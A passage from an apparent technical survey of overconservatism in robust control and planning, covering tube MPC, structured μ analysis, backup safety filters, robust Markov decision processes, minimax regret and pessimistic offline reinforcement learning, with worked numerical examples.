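Scokaert and Mayne (1998), in *Min-max feedback model predictive control for constrained linear systems*, instead include feedback in the optimisation. Their planner chooses its later actions for each possible sequence of disturbances. They report that this performs better than standard model predictive control and avoids the feasibility problems of the worst-case versions. The drawback is that it requires a lot of computation. Kerrigan and Maciejowski note that for linear systems a planner need only consider the most extreme disturbances, but that the number of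 combinations grows exponentially with the horizon. With two extremes per step, there are 16 combinations over four steps and more than a million over twenty.

Tube methods are a compromise that needs less computation. The designer fixes a feedback rule in advance, and the planner plans a single path as if there were no disturbances. The rule keeps the real system inside a tube around that path, and the planner keeps the path far enough from the limits for the whole tube to fit. For the object on the line, suppose the rule corrects a fraction K of any deviation from the path. A deviation e then becomes (1 − K)e + w at the next step.

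| Fraction corrected, K | Half-width of the tube after 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps | Eventual half-width | Where the path may go in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No limit | Nowhere |
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | 2 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −2 to 2 |

The first row is the fixed plan again. *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) describes the two most widely used versions. One widens the margin step by step, as in the table, and the other applies the eventual width from the start, which is more cautious in the early steps.

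The same growth appears when the model is learned. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds feedback to its predictions because, with fixed inputs, the predicted ranges "can quickly grow unreasonably large." Some earlier controllers that re-estimate their model while running also widened the error bound with the horizon to allow for future estimates. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) holds the current estimate fixed within each plan, so the bound no longer depends on the horizon length.

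Feedback helps only if the controller can make large enough corrections. If each correction could be at most 0.5, a run of disturbances of +1 would push the object at least 0.5 further every step, and it would be outside the limits by the seventh step whatever rule the controller followed. A planner that reports having no safe plan in this case is correct.

### Errors that cannot combine

Margins also become too wide when a designer treats related errors as unrelated. Suppose a wet road and overheated brakes can each reduce the vehicle's braking by up to 3 m/s². A designer who adds these reductions gets d = 6, which leaves no braking in the worst case, so the vehicle never moves. But tyre grip and brake force each limit deceleration, and the lower limit applies. With a wet road and hot brakes together, both limits are 3 m/s², so the vehicle still brakes at that rate and stops in 67 m. Setting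 d = 3 therefore covers wet roads, hot brakes and both at once, and excludes only a total loss of braking, which these conditions cannot cause.

Robust control has a general test for whether a system stays stable despite unknown errors. Engineers draw the known system M and the errors Δ as two boxes in a loop, each box's output feeding the other. They then check whether any error within the bound could make the loop unstable, so that signals grow without limit. If Δ could be anything with a size below 1, the answer depends only on how much M can amplify a signal. Doyle (1985) points out in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design* that a test based only on this amplification can be "arbitrarily conservative" when the real errors belong to separate parts of the system.

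For example, suppose errors in one machine reach a second machine amplified ten times, and nothing travels back. Errors inside the two machines cannot form a loop, so they cannot make the system unstable, however large they are. The unstructured test also covers an error that carries a tenth of the second machine's signal back to the first, even though no such path exists. This error would close a loop with a gain of 10 × 0.1 = 1, so under that test an error of size 0.1 is enough to risk instability.

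Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982), in *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*, introduced a measure that leaves out such imaginary errors, the structured singular value μ. It is defined by

1/μ(M) = the smallest size of Δ, among errors of the permitted form, for which det(I − MΔ) = 0.

The determinant reaches zero when the loop is on the edge of instability, so a large μ means that a small error can bring the loop to that edge. No permitted error does this for the two machines, so their μ is 0. If μ is at most 1, no permitted error smaller than 1 can destabilize the loop. Calculating μ exactly is hard, so engineers work with upper and lower bounds. In Doyle's numerical trials these were usually within about 15% of each other, but with several uncertain physical constants the upper bound could be far too high. Some overconservatism therefore comes from the calculation rather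 than from the description of the errors.

Araga, Natu and HosseinNia (2026), in *Structured μ-Synthesis for Nanopositioners under Payload-Induced Uncertainties*, measured the benefit of including structure in the description of uncertainty for a real design problem. Their nanopositioner, a stage that makes extremely fine movements, vibrates at several natural frequencies. These fall as the load gets heavier, with the lowest dropping from 179 to 156 Hz. They designed a controller to damp that vibration, using three descriptions of the same measurements. In the table, 1/μ is the share of the modelled error for which the guarantee holds.

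| How the model describes the errors | μ | 1/μ | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unstructured error for everything | 2.54 | 39% | 8 s |
| Separate error for the first vibration | 1.31 | 76% | 490 s |
| Separate errors for the first, third and fourth vibrations | 1 | 100% | 3,092 s |

All three controllers reduced the first vibration by about 10 decibels, a factor of about three. The more detailed models recovered the guarantee but gave no extra damping. A team that had only the first model might well have weakened its controller, or shrunk its error bounds until the calculation gave the guarantee.

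These results come from simulations based on the measurements, and Araga and colleagues had not yet tested the controllers on the device. They had also relaxed the performance target near the third and fourth vibrations, because their models might overstate the uncertainty there. Even the most detailed model allows the vibration frequencies to shift independently, although a heavier load lowers them all together, so the controllers are probably still more cautious than they need to be.

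Removing impossible combinations is very different from lowering the pump planner's threshold, because the designer has a physical reason for each exclusion. That reason can still be wrong. For example, if the two machines share a power supply that carries signals backwards, the structured test will miss a real danger that the crude one would have caught.

### When stopping is a safe fallback

A robust invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves under a given controller, for any disturbances within their bound. Kerrigan and Maciejowski recount that early worst-case methods could steer a system to a target but not keep it there, until designers required the target to be robustly invariant. For the object on the line, the range from −1 to 1 is robustly invariant under u = −x, and so is the range from −3 to 3 if the controller can make corrections as large as 3. The controller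 has to keep acting to guarantee this, because with u = 0 neither range is invariant and the object can drift from the centre past the limit in four steps.

A backup controller is a rule for bringing a system into a safe set and keeping it there. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) requires it to do this from some surrounding states without breaking any limits on the way. Those states are called recoverable.

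Stopping can serve as a backup controller only if the system stays within its limits throughout braking and after it has stopped, under every model in the uncertainty set. If these conditions hold, the controller can check before each normal action whether stopping would still be safe from every state that action might lead to. If so, it takes the action, and if not, it brakes.

This procedure never runs out of options if it starts from a recoverable state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives the proof for a system with known dynamics. After the system takes one step of a safe braking manoeuvre, the remaining steps still lead to the same safe stop, so the new state is also recoverable. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) applies the same idea by storing the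 last safe plan. Each time it has to intervene, it carries out the next step of that plan, and once the robot has stopped, it adds a command to stay stopped.

A vehicle must be able to stay within its limits, as well as being within them now. With a braking deceleration of d = 3 m/s² and an obstacle 50 m ahead, the vehicle has broken no limit at either 17 or 20 m/s, but its state is recoverable only at 17 m/s, because stopping takes about 48 m from that speed and about 67 m from 20 m/s.

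A robot parked in an empty warehouse aisle passes the second test easily because it can stay there all night, but a jet can't pass it because it has to keep moving to stay in the air. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes fallbacks for a jet and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that have to stay inside a boundary. The quadrotor slows to a hover, and it did so in time from more than 100 km/h. The jet, a modified F-16, makes a level 180-degree turn and flies back the way it came.

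The radius of that turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. At 200 m/s and a bank angle of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 km, so a jet heading straight for the boundary must start turning at least that far away. Like the stopping distance, the radius grows with the square of the speed. Unlike the vehicle's planner, however, the jet's planner cannot respond to a severe worst case by choosing a speed of zero.

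The system blends the pilot's commands with the fallback and gives the fallback more weight as the predicted safety margin shrinks. In 14 tests in September 2024, the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, but the jet stayed within its altitude limits and its boundary. The force on the pilot exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the real controls responded less simply than the modelled ones. The system also intervened relatively far above the altitude floor. Singletary and colleagues call this conservative and suggest better fallback manoeuvres as one remedy. This makes sense because a better manoeuvre makes more states recoverable without weakening the guarantee. The fallback turn is safe only with respect to the limits the designers listed, and they left avoiding other aircraft to future work.

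### When no safe command exists

The program that makes these checks, called a safety filter, sits between the normal controller and the machine and changes a command only when necessary. One common kind searches the commands that meet a safety condition for the one closest to the proposed command. If the brakes or motors are too weak, there may be no command that meets the condition.

At 20 m/s with d up to 3, the vehicle may need 67 m to stop. If an obstacle is 50 m away, a filter that approves only actions guaranteed to stop the vehicle in time will reject every action. The planner is then paralysed while the vehicle keeps moving at 20 m/s.

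Full braking is still the best choice. Under the worst model, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 10 m/s instead of 20, with a quarter of the energy. If d is 0, it stops with 17 m to spare. A filter that reports an error and leaves the previous command running gives up both benefits. Losing the guarantee is a reason to raise an alarm, but it does not make the remaining commands equally bad.

Two of the three filters that Kim and colleagues review, Model Predictive Shielding and gatekeeper, are rightly designed to switch to the backup controller whenever their check fails, even if nothing shows that the backup will succeed. The third, Backup CBF, solves an optimisation problem to find the nearest acceptable command, and its published form has no default for when that problem has no solution.

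Most recent work tries to keep the machine out of such states. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) does this for vehicles with limited braking by requiring that a backup manoeuvre within the brakes' real limits always be available. The main difficulty is finding a backup controller and a matching safe set that satisfy all the conditions. Even then, the guarantee covers only a vehicle that starts in a recoverable state and meets nothing worse than the model allows. If a crate falls off a lorry 20 m ahead, the vehicle may be outside the safe set before the filter can act.

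### Filters that retreat too often

Keeping a retreat open at every moment can also stop a machine from finishing its work. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot travelling along a corridor to a goal while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's fallback was to drive into a side pocket and wait, and the goal also counted as safe. They averaged the results over five trials.

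| Filter | Plan that must be safe | Time under normal control | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | Retreat now, with the command adjusted to keep this possible | 28.8% | No |
| Model Predictive Shielding | Continue for 0.1 s, then retreat | 55.3% | No |
| gatekeeper | Continue for any time up to 10 s, then retreat | 87.5% | Yes |

With the first two filters, the robot goes back into the pocket whenever the obstacle approaches, and it never gets through. With gatekeeper, the robot hides once, lets the obstacle pass and then leaves, because the filter can find a later moment from which the fallback works. Gatekeeper necessarily accepts every state that Model Predictive Shielding accepts, since 0.1 s is one of the times it tries. As with feedback, the improvement comes from considering more plans against the same dangers. But gatekeeper may rely on predictions of the obstacle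 up to 22 seconds ahead, compared with about 12 for Model Predictive Shielding, so it is more vulnerable if the obstacle changes speed.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) addresses how a safety filter should choose among safe actions. A filter that replaces each unsafe action with a fixed safe one can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck permanently. The paper's filter simulates several steps ahead, including its own future interventions, and picks the safe action with the best predicted result. In simulated grid worlds, even a short look ahead could be enough to find the best route.

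A filter can also be too cautious because it cannot distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones. Mootz and colleagues studied this with a simulated ball that has to reach a goal in a maze containing a single block visible only through the camera. When the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes. One filter used the planner's own compressed version of the camera image, and another used a separate version trained only to predict danger. The researchers set each filter to let through about 2% of hazardous actions.

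Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals but hit a wall in 37% of all episodes and the block in 11%. With the more cautious filter, which used the planner's version, it hit a wall in only 1% of episodes and the block in 3%, but reached only 39% of the goals. With the separately trained version, the ball again reached 72% of the goals and hit the block in only 1% of episodes, but it hit a wall in 6%.

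The planner's version of the scene had lost the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that were identical except for the block's position, with the same action safe in one and hazardous in the other. The first filter gave the same verdict on both scenes in every pair, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. The separately trained filter told 86% of the pairs apart. On recorded data, the first filter refused 30% of safe actions, nearly twice as many as the second, and let through 15% of the hazards caused by the block, compared with 3% for the second. Making the first filter stricter would catch more of those hazards, but whenever it refused the hazardous action in one of these pairs, it would also refuse the safe one.

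## Robust decision processes that assume the worst at every step

Robust control mostly bounds the size of a disturbance or a modelling error. In many other planning problems, the uncertain quantity is a probability, such as the chance that a machine part fails or a patient recovers. The standard model for these problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for taking each action in each state, and a probability of moving to each possible next state.

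A planner solves it by working backwards. Once it knows what every next state is worth, it can find the best action in the current one. The value of state s is

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ],

where r is the reward, p is the probability of moving to s′, the sum runs over all next states, and γ is the discount factor. This is the Bellman equation. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner has a set P(s, a) of possible probabilities for each state and action, and it uses the ones that give the lowest value:

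V(s) = max over a of { min over p in P(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′) · V(s′) ] }.

Satia and Lave studied such processes in 1973. The modern theory comes from Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003). Journal versions of both appeared in 2005. The theory appeals partly because its methods are fast. Nilim and El Ghaoui reported that their method adds robustness "at practically no extra computing cost." On random problems with 500 states and ten actions, Iyengar's robust calculation took about 9 seconds, compared with about 5 for the ordinary one.

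### Twenty legs

Suppose a drone could carry medicine along a route of 20 legs. On each leg, it has a 1% chance of failing in calm air and a 5% chance in gusts. Delivery is worth 10, and a failure on any leg loses the medicine and is worth 0. The alternative is to wait for a van that will certainly arrive tomorrow, when the medicine will be worth 5.

The robust Bellman equation is solved backwards from the last leg. Before that leg, the worst-case value of flying is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Before the last two legs, it is 0.95 × 9.5, or about 9.0. At take-off, with 20 legs to go, it is only 3.6, because the chance of 20 successes in a row is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Waiting is worth 5, so the planner waits. If the air were calm for the whole flight, the drone would have an 82% chance of arriving and the flight would be worth 8.2. Feedback helped where fixed plans failed in robust control, but it doesn't help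 here because the drone cannot recover from a failure.

### Why each step has its own worst case

The planner assumed gusts on all 20 legs because the equation takes a separate minimum at each one. Taking separate minimums is valid only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the probabilities at one state don't restrict those at any other. The set then contains every combination of the local possibilities, just as a rectangle contains every combination of a width and a height. In the strictest form, the probabilities for different actions in the same state don't restrict each other either.

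Researchers make this assumption mainly because it keeps the calculation manageable. If the worst probabilities at one step depend on those at another, the planner can no longer solve the steps one at a time. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, cite a 2013 result by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Even finding the worst-case value of a single policy is NP-hard.

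The drawback is that the planner guards against combinations of conditions that cannot occur together. Suppose the drone flies ten legs out and the same ten back in a steady wind. On each leg, it fails 5% of the time when flying into the wind and 1% of the time with the wind behind it. The wind may blow either way, so any leg could be into the wind. The rectangular planner assumes that every leg is, so it still values the flight at 3.6 and waits. But the drone cannot have a headwind in both directions. Its chance of success is 0.95¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰, or 54%, whichever way the wind blows. The flight is worth 5.4, and the drone should go. Derman and colleagues compare a rectangular planner to a chess player who prepares for the worst reply in every position, including positions that could not arise in the same game.

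Iyengar gives an example in which the assumption contradicts something the planner knows for certain. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportions. Suppose between 10 and 50 are blue. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is one in three whatever the mixture. A rectangular planner treats the two announcements as separate steps and assumes the worst at each. The chance that the ball is not green is lowest with 10 blue balls, at 40/90. The chance that a ball known not to be green is red is lowest with 50 blue balls, at 30/80. Multiplying these two chances gives a one in six chance of red, half the true figure.

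Rectangularity does not always exaggerate the worst case. If a faulty motor could give the drone a 5% failure rate on every leg, the worst case really is 36%. Iyengar also proved that if a policy always treats a given state the same way, its worst case is the same whether the probabilities are fixed or can change at each visit. A policy that learns from earlier visits can do better when the probabilities are fixed.

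Iyengar's tests suggest that the overall loss can be modest. In an optimal stopping problem, the planner watches a state change at random and decides at each step whether to stop and collect a reward or continue and incur a penalty. Iyengar generated random problems with 100 or 200 states and 10 or 20 steps, estimated the probabilities from simulated records, and compared a robust policy with one that trusted the estimates. With uncertainty sets built for 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less if the estimates were exactly right, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. Iyengar called these results preliminary and suggested that the two policies differed in only a few critical states. The 2.5 figure also assumes a rectangular worst case, so it overstates the protection wherever the errors could not all occur together.

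In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) make the standard model's pessimism explicit. They prove that solving a rectangular process is equivalent to playing a turn-based game against an opponent who sees each action and then picks the probabilities, choosing anew each time.

One way to reduce overconservatism is to model what the steps have in common. Goyal and Grand-Clement treat every transition as a fixed blend of a few underlying factors, so one unknown factor can affect many states at once. If the factors are unrelated to each other, the planner can still find the best policy efficiently. In their two numerical examples, this approach gave better worst-case and ordinary performance than a rectangular set. However, the designer has to know the blend in advance, and the efficient method does not cover every kind of dependence.

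### Limiting the number of bad steps

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) uses a simpler restriction. Every step has normal probabilities and a set of worse ones, and the planner assumes that at most D steps will depart from normal. These are the results for the original 20-leg route, with calm air as normal.

| Most gusty legs allowed, D | Worst-case chance of success | Value of flying | Choice |
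|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 8.2 | Fly |
| 2 | 75% | 7.5 | Fly |
| 11 | 52% | 5.2 | Fly |
| 12 | 49.9% | 4.99 | Wait |
| 20 | 36% | 3.6 | Wait |

The planner can still work backwards if it tracks d, the number of bad steps left in the budget. At each step it compares the value if the step is normal, which leaves the budget at d, with the value if the step is bad, which reduces it to d − 1, and takes the lower of the two. Computation grows only in proportion to the starting budget, D.

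This method requires the planner to notice each bad step after it happens, as a helicopter crew would notice a storm. If the bad states are fixed in advance and the planner cannot see them, the problem is NP-hard again. Mannor and colleagues found an exception when only the rewards are uncertain, but *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) shows that it depends on letting the planner randomise. If the planner cannot randomise, the problem is hard even with two stages and a single reward that can deviate.

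Mannor and colleagues tested the version with visible deviations on a simulated shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. The shop can hold 20 items and pays for storage, plus a fine when it runs out. About ten customers come on a normal day, but 20 arrive at once on a "rush" day. The researchers ran 100,000 simulations and tried three rush probabilities. With a budget near the expected number of rushes, the shop did about as well as one planned using the true probability. It did worse with a budget of zero and with a budget of 100, which is equivalent to ordinary worst-case planning.

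The guarantee no longer holds if more than D steps go wrong. The probability of that depends on whether the bad steps have a common cause. If each of the 20 legs of the drone's route independently has a 5% chance of gusts, more than two legs will be gusty on about 7.5% of flights, and more than 11 on fewer than one in ten billion, so a budget of 11 is extremely safe. But if a single weather front can cover the whole route, the number of gusty legs is either 0 or 20, and the guarantee fails whenever a front arrives unless the budget is 20.

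As with the pump planner's threshold, an operator can get the drone into the air by lowering D from 12 to 11 without checking the weather.

### Ignoring the least likely models

The percentile objective, which Delage and Mannor proposed in 2010, drops the worst outcomes by probability. The designer chooses a small tolerance ε, and the planner looks for the policy that reaches the highest value y with probability at least 1 − ε:

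maximise y over all policies π, subject to Pr[ V(π, ν) ≥ y ] ≥ 1 − ε.

Here the probability is over which model ν is true. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a weather front covers the drone's entire route and that otherwise the air is calm. With a tolerance of 5%, the planner can disregard the front, so it values the flight at 8.2 and flies. With a tolerance of 1%, it has to count the front, so it values the flight at 3.6 and waits. If the gusts instead strike each leg independently with a 5% chance, the planner flies at both tolerances.

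So a planner using a percentile method needs a probability distribution over complete models, including how the errors are related. Mannor and colleagues consider this a disadvantage, because planning with a budget requires no distribution. The calculation doesn't require one, but choosing a sensible budget takes much the same knowledge.

A percentile also ignores how bad the excluded outcomes are. With a tolerance of 5%, the planner would still fly even if the front could bring the drone down on a school. The objective is therefore reasonable for managing a shop's stock, where the excluded losses are limited, but a poor choice where the rare outcome is the reason for caution.

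### Counting what waiting gives up

Minimax regret keeps every model but judges the policies differently. The regret of a policy under a model is the gap between its value and the highest value that any policy could achieve if that model were true. The planner minimises the largest gap:

min over π of { max over ν in M of [ V*(ν) − V(π, ν) ] },

where V*(ν) is the best achievable value under ν. Xu and Mannor proposed this in 2009 as a less conservative goal than maximin. For the drone, it is enough to check the two extreme models.

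| | Value if calm | Value if gusty | Regret if calm | Regret if gusty | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 8.2 | 3.6 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Wait | 5 | 5 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |

The regret planner flies, even though it still treats gusts on every leg as possible. Maximin waits because waiting is worth 5 under both models. Maximin would count any harm that waiting caused, as it did when the pump burst under model D, but a missed opportunity does not lower the value of waiting. Regret counts the missed opportunity because it compares each policy with the best one possible under the same model. If the regret planner can randomise, it can reduce its largest expected regret to just under 1 by flying 69% of the time.

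Minimizing the largest regret can also lead to gambles that a maximin planner would refuse. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) describes an aggressive treatment that has the best outcome for most patients but harms a minority. Suppose a mild treatment gives every patient 2 extra years of life, while an aggressive one gives some patients 10 extra years and shortens the others' lives by 5, and no test can distinguish the two groups. The largest regret is 8 years for the mild treatment and 7 for the aggressive one. A regret planner that has to pick one of the two therefore picks the aggressive treatment, while a maximin planner picks the mild one.

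If most patients would benefit, as in Rigter's example, the regret planner's choice may well be right. But it would choose the same treatment if only 1% of patients benefited, when the average result would be a loss of nearly 5 years, because minimax regret takes no more account of probability than maximin does. A maximin planner can fail to act because of one far-fetched model in which acting is disastrous, while a regret planner can act because of one in which the benefits are huge. Planners tend to choose actions that a faulty model overrates, so the regret planner's weakness is at least as worrying.

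Regret also depends on which options are available. Suppose the hospital could call an army helicopter that comes only in bad weather, so that calling it is worth 8 in gusts and 0 in calm air. The largest regret for flying the drone rises to 4.4, because the helicopter would have done better in gusts. The largest regret is still 3.2 for waiting, and it is 8.2 for calling the helicopter. The planner now waits for the van, although the only change is an extra option that it doesn't use.

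Minimax regret is also hard to compute. The optimal value, V*, depends on the whole model, so a method that picks the worst model separately at each step compares the policy with optimal values from different models. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, reduce this problem by allowing the model to change only once every n steps. A larger n gives a tighter estimate of the regret, but the computation can grow exponentially.

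They tested this on three kinds of simulated problem. The first was choosing among three treatments each day for a week, for patients who might respond in any of 15 ways, with 250 randomly generated versions. The second was steering an underwater glider across part of the Norwegian Sea, with 12 hourly forecasts of the currents as the possible models. The third was a rescue mission through swamps and obstacles whose exact positions were unknown. The new method generally had a lower maximum regret than maximin and most of the other methods, and it improved as n grew. One of the other methods also did well but could not finish the medical problems within the ten-minute limit. Because the tests measured regret, they show that minimising it takes a purpose-built method, but they give little evidence about whether patients or gliders are better off. The 2020 paper called the method exact when the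 uncertainties at different steps are independent. Rigter's thesis corrects this and describes the method as an approximation.

### Never worse than the current policy

A hospital or company that already has a working policy may care less about the best possible policy than about not making things worse. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, compare each new policy with the existing one, the baseline π_B, under the same model:

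max over π of { min over ν in M of [ V(π, ν) − V(π_B, ν) ] }.

The baseline itself scores 0, so the chosen policy can never be worse than the baseline under any model in the set.

The usual test is much stricter and accepts a new policy only if its worst-case value is above the baseline's best-case value. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, a later step yields either +10 or −10, and neither policy can affect which. The new policy gains 1 at an earlier step, so its total is 11 or −9, while the baseline's is 10 or −10. The usual test compares −9 with +10 and rejects the new policy, just as it would reject the baseline if compared with itself. When both policies are evaluated under the same model, the new one is always better by 1.

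Sometimes the planner must randomise to get a guaranteed gain. Suppose one change improves on the baseline by 1 under the first of two models and by nothing under the second, and another change does the reverse. Neither change alone guarantees any improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an average gain of one half.

Finding the best policy by this standard is NP-hard, so Petrik and colleagues use a shortcut: they assume that the model has no errors about the baseline's own actions and solve the ordinary robust problem that remains. They tested it on a simulated website, averaging 40 runs, and on a battery that buys and sells electricity, averaging 5 runs. In the website problem, the shortcut reliably improved on the baseline, and its advantage over the other methods was greatest when data were scarce. A planner that treated the estimated model as exact could do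 much worse than the baseline. In the battery problem, the shortcut gave the best result in most cases.

The assumption is convenient because the data usually come from running the baseline, which is also why methods that learn from fixed data often penalise departures from the baseline. But the assumption treats the status quo as fully understood. The designer who entered 0 for leaving the pump alone under every model made the same assumption.

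The exact method also has a problem in the pump example if waiting is the baseline. Repairing beats waiting by 10, 11 and 130 under models A, B and D, but is worse by 100 under C. Because of C, the planner keeps waiting, although both maximin and minimax regret would choose to repair with all four models in the set. The new policy is no worse than the old one, as guaranteed, but under D the old one bursts the pump. Comparing with a baseline is therefore dangerous when continuing the current policy is itself the hazard, though it is a good rule for improving a policy that already works.

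### Choosing among equally safe policies

Unlike all of these objectives, the tie-breaker from Abate and colleagues gives up none of maximin's protection. Their algorithm first finds all the policies with the best worst-case value, then keeps the ones of those that do best under the most favourable probabilities in the set. If several are left, it compares how quickly their values improve as the probabilities move away from the worst case.

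They tested it on a robot crossing a slippery grid in as few steps as possible. For each direction the robot had two actions. One slipped with a known probability, and the other with a probability that could be anywhere from a lower value up to the known one. The other action is never worse and may be better, but both have the same worst case. On a grid of 10,000 squares, PRISM, a widely used program for analysing such models, chose the better action in 85% of squares when the input listed it first and in only 21% when the input listed it second. The second calculation raised both figures to 100% and increased the running time from about 50 seconds to about 55.

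An arbitrary choice between equally safe policies can therefore waste a good deal of value, and avoiding this takes a few seconds. This does not help the drone, because its options are not tied: waiting guarantees 5 and flying guarantees 3.6. Abate and colleagues want to extend the method to policies whose worst-case value is merely close to the best. The drone would fly only if "close" included a gap of 1.4, which is more than a quarter of what waiting guarantees.

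## Performance lost to excess pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

In a robust decision process, the designer supplies the planner's uncertainty set, but a system that learns from records has to infer it. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed collection of past experience, such as hospital charts or logs of human driving, and the learner cannot try new actions. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe a version that applies the maximin rule directly. Its uncertainty set contains every world model that fits the records nearly as well as the best one. This is hard to do with neural networks, so most practical methods simply penalize actions that have little data behind them.

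The behaviour policy, meaning the policy that produced the records, is the default here, as waiting or braking was in the earlier examples. Suppose every driver in a set of logs does 70 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. Driving at 50 is then untested, so a pessimistic learner will avoid it. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an offline learner inherits its coverage of the possible situations from the behaviour policy and cannot improve it. Cohen and Hutter's agent could ask its mentor about a new situation, but an offline learner has only the mentor's past choices. Too much pessimism therefore makes an offline learner repeat what the people in the records did, including their mistakes, and seldom makes it idle unless they were idle.

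### An option with only 25 trials

Suppose a learner must choose between two options whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Option A has averaged 0.50 over 10,000 trials and option B has averaged 0.70 over 25. The learner scores each option by its average minus c/√n, where n is the number of trials and c sets the degree of pessimism.

| c | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | B |
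| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.60 | B |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 | B |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.30 | A |

The choice switches from B to A as c rises past about 1.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, both true values exceed their scores with at least 95% probability once c reaches about 1.36. A learner that requires 95% confidence therefore picks A. It would pick B only if it allowed a failure rate of about 22% or more.

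Yet B is probably the better option. Its average has a standard error of at most 0.1, so A's average is at least two standard errors lower. Without other information, the chance that B is better is about 98%. The pessimistic learner forgoes a likely gain of 0.2 because B's true value, unlike A's, could be much lower than its average.

If B were one of many barely tried options, the case for it would be much weaker. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, each with 25 trials and a true value of 0.50. The highest observed average will typically be around 0.8, purely by luck. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect spurious correlation. It is the same bias that inflated the estimated gains in the refugee simulation, and it is strongest for the actions with the fewest trials. The bias gets worse in tasks with many steps, because an overestimate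 at a late step raises the estimates for every step that leads to it.

Unlike an offline learner, an online learner could try B again. If B's average held at 0.70, 58 more trials would be enough for the learner to choose B even at c = 2.

### Penalties and conservative values

Jin and colleagues turn the c/√n rule into a method for tasks with many steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step like the robust Bellman equation, but it subtracts a penalty where the robust planner would search for the worst probabilities:

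Q(s, a) = [estimated reward + value of the next state] − Γ(s, a).

Here Q(s, a) is the score of taking action a in state s. The penalty Γ must, with high probability, exceed the estimation error for every state and action at once. It is the exploration bonus of online learning with the sign reversed. Some methods that learn a simulator of the environment subtract a similar penalty from each predicted reward, so a policy trained in the simulator gains little from parts of it that the data barely support.

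Conservative Q-Learning, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, needs no explicit estimate of the uncertainty. While a neural network learns the scores from the records, the method adds a term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

α · [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ].

The sum runs over all actions available in state s, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm stays close to the highest score of any action, so training lowers high scores unless they belong to actions in the records.

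Suppose a state has one recorded action with a score of 1 and one unseen action that the network has overestimated at 3. With α = 1, the extra term is about 2.1. It falls to 0.7 if the unseen action's score drops to 1, and to 0.05 if it drops to −2. The two actions are tied at 1, so any lower score for the unseen action makes the learner choose the recorded one. Training can still reduce the term by lowering the unseen score further, and no data directly oppose this because the records contain no outcome for that action.

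Other methods keep the whole policy close to the behaviour policy. They usually penalise the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' action probabilities. Jiang and Xie consider this penalty weak because the ratio can become very large before its logarithm does.

### What pessimism can guarantee

Under the simple scoring rule, pessimism limits how much the learner can lose if every average is within its penalty of the true value. In that case, the chosen option is worth at least its score. That score is at least the best option's score, which is at least the best option's true value minus twice its penalty. The learner therefore loses at most twice the best option's penalty. With c = 2, the loss is at most 0.04 if A is the best option and at most 0.80 if B is. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, a bound of 0.80 guarantees almost nothing.

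Jin and colleagues prove the same for problems with many steps. The loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path, so gaps in the data about bad policies don't matter. They also prove that in linear problems, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features, no method can do much better in the worst case. The remaining difference depends only on the number of features and steps.

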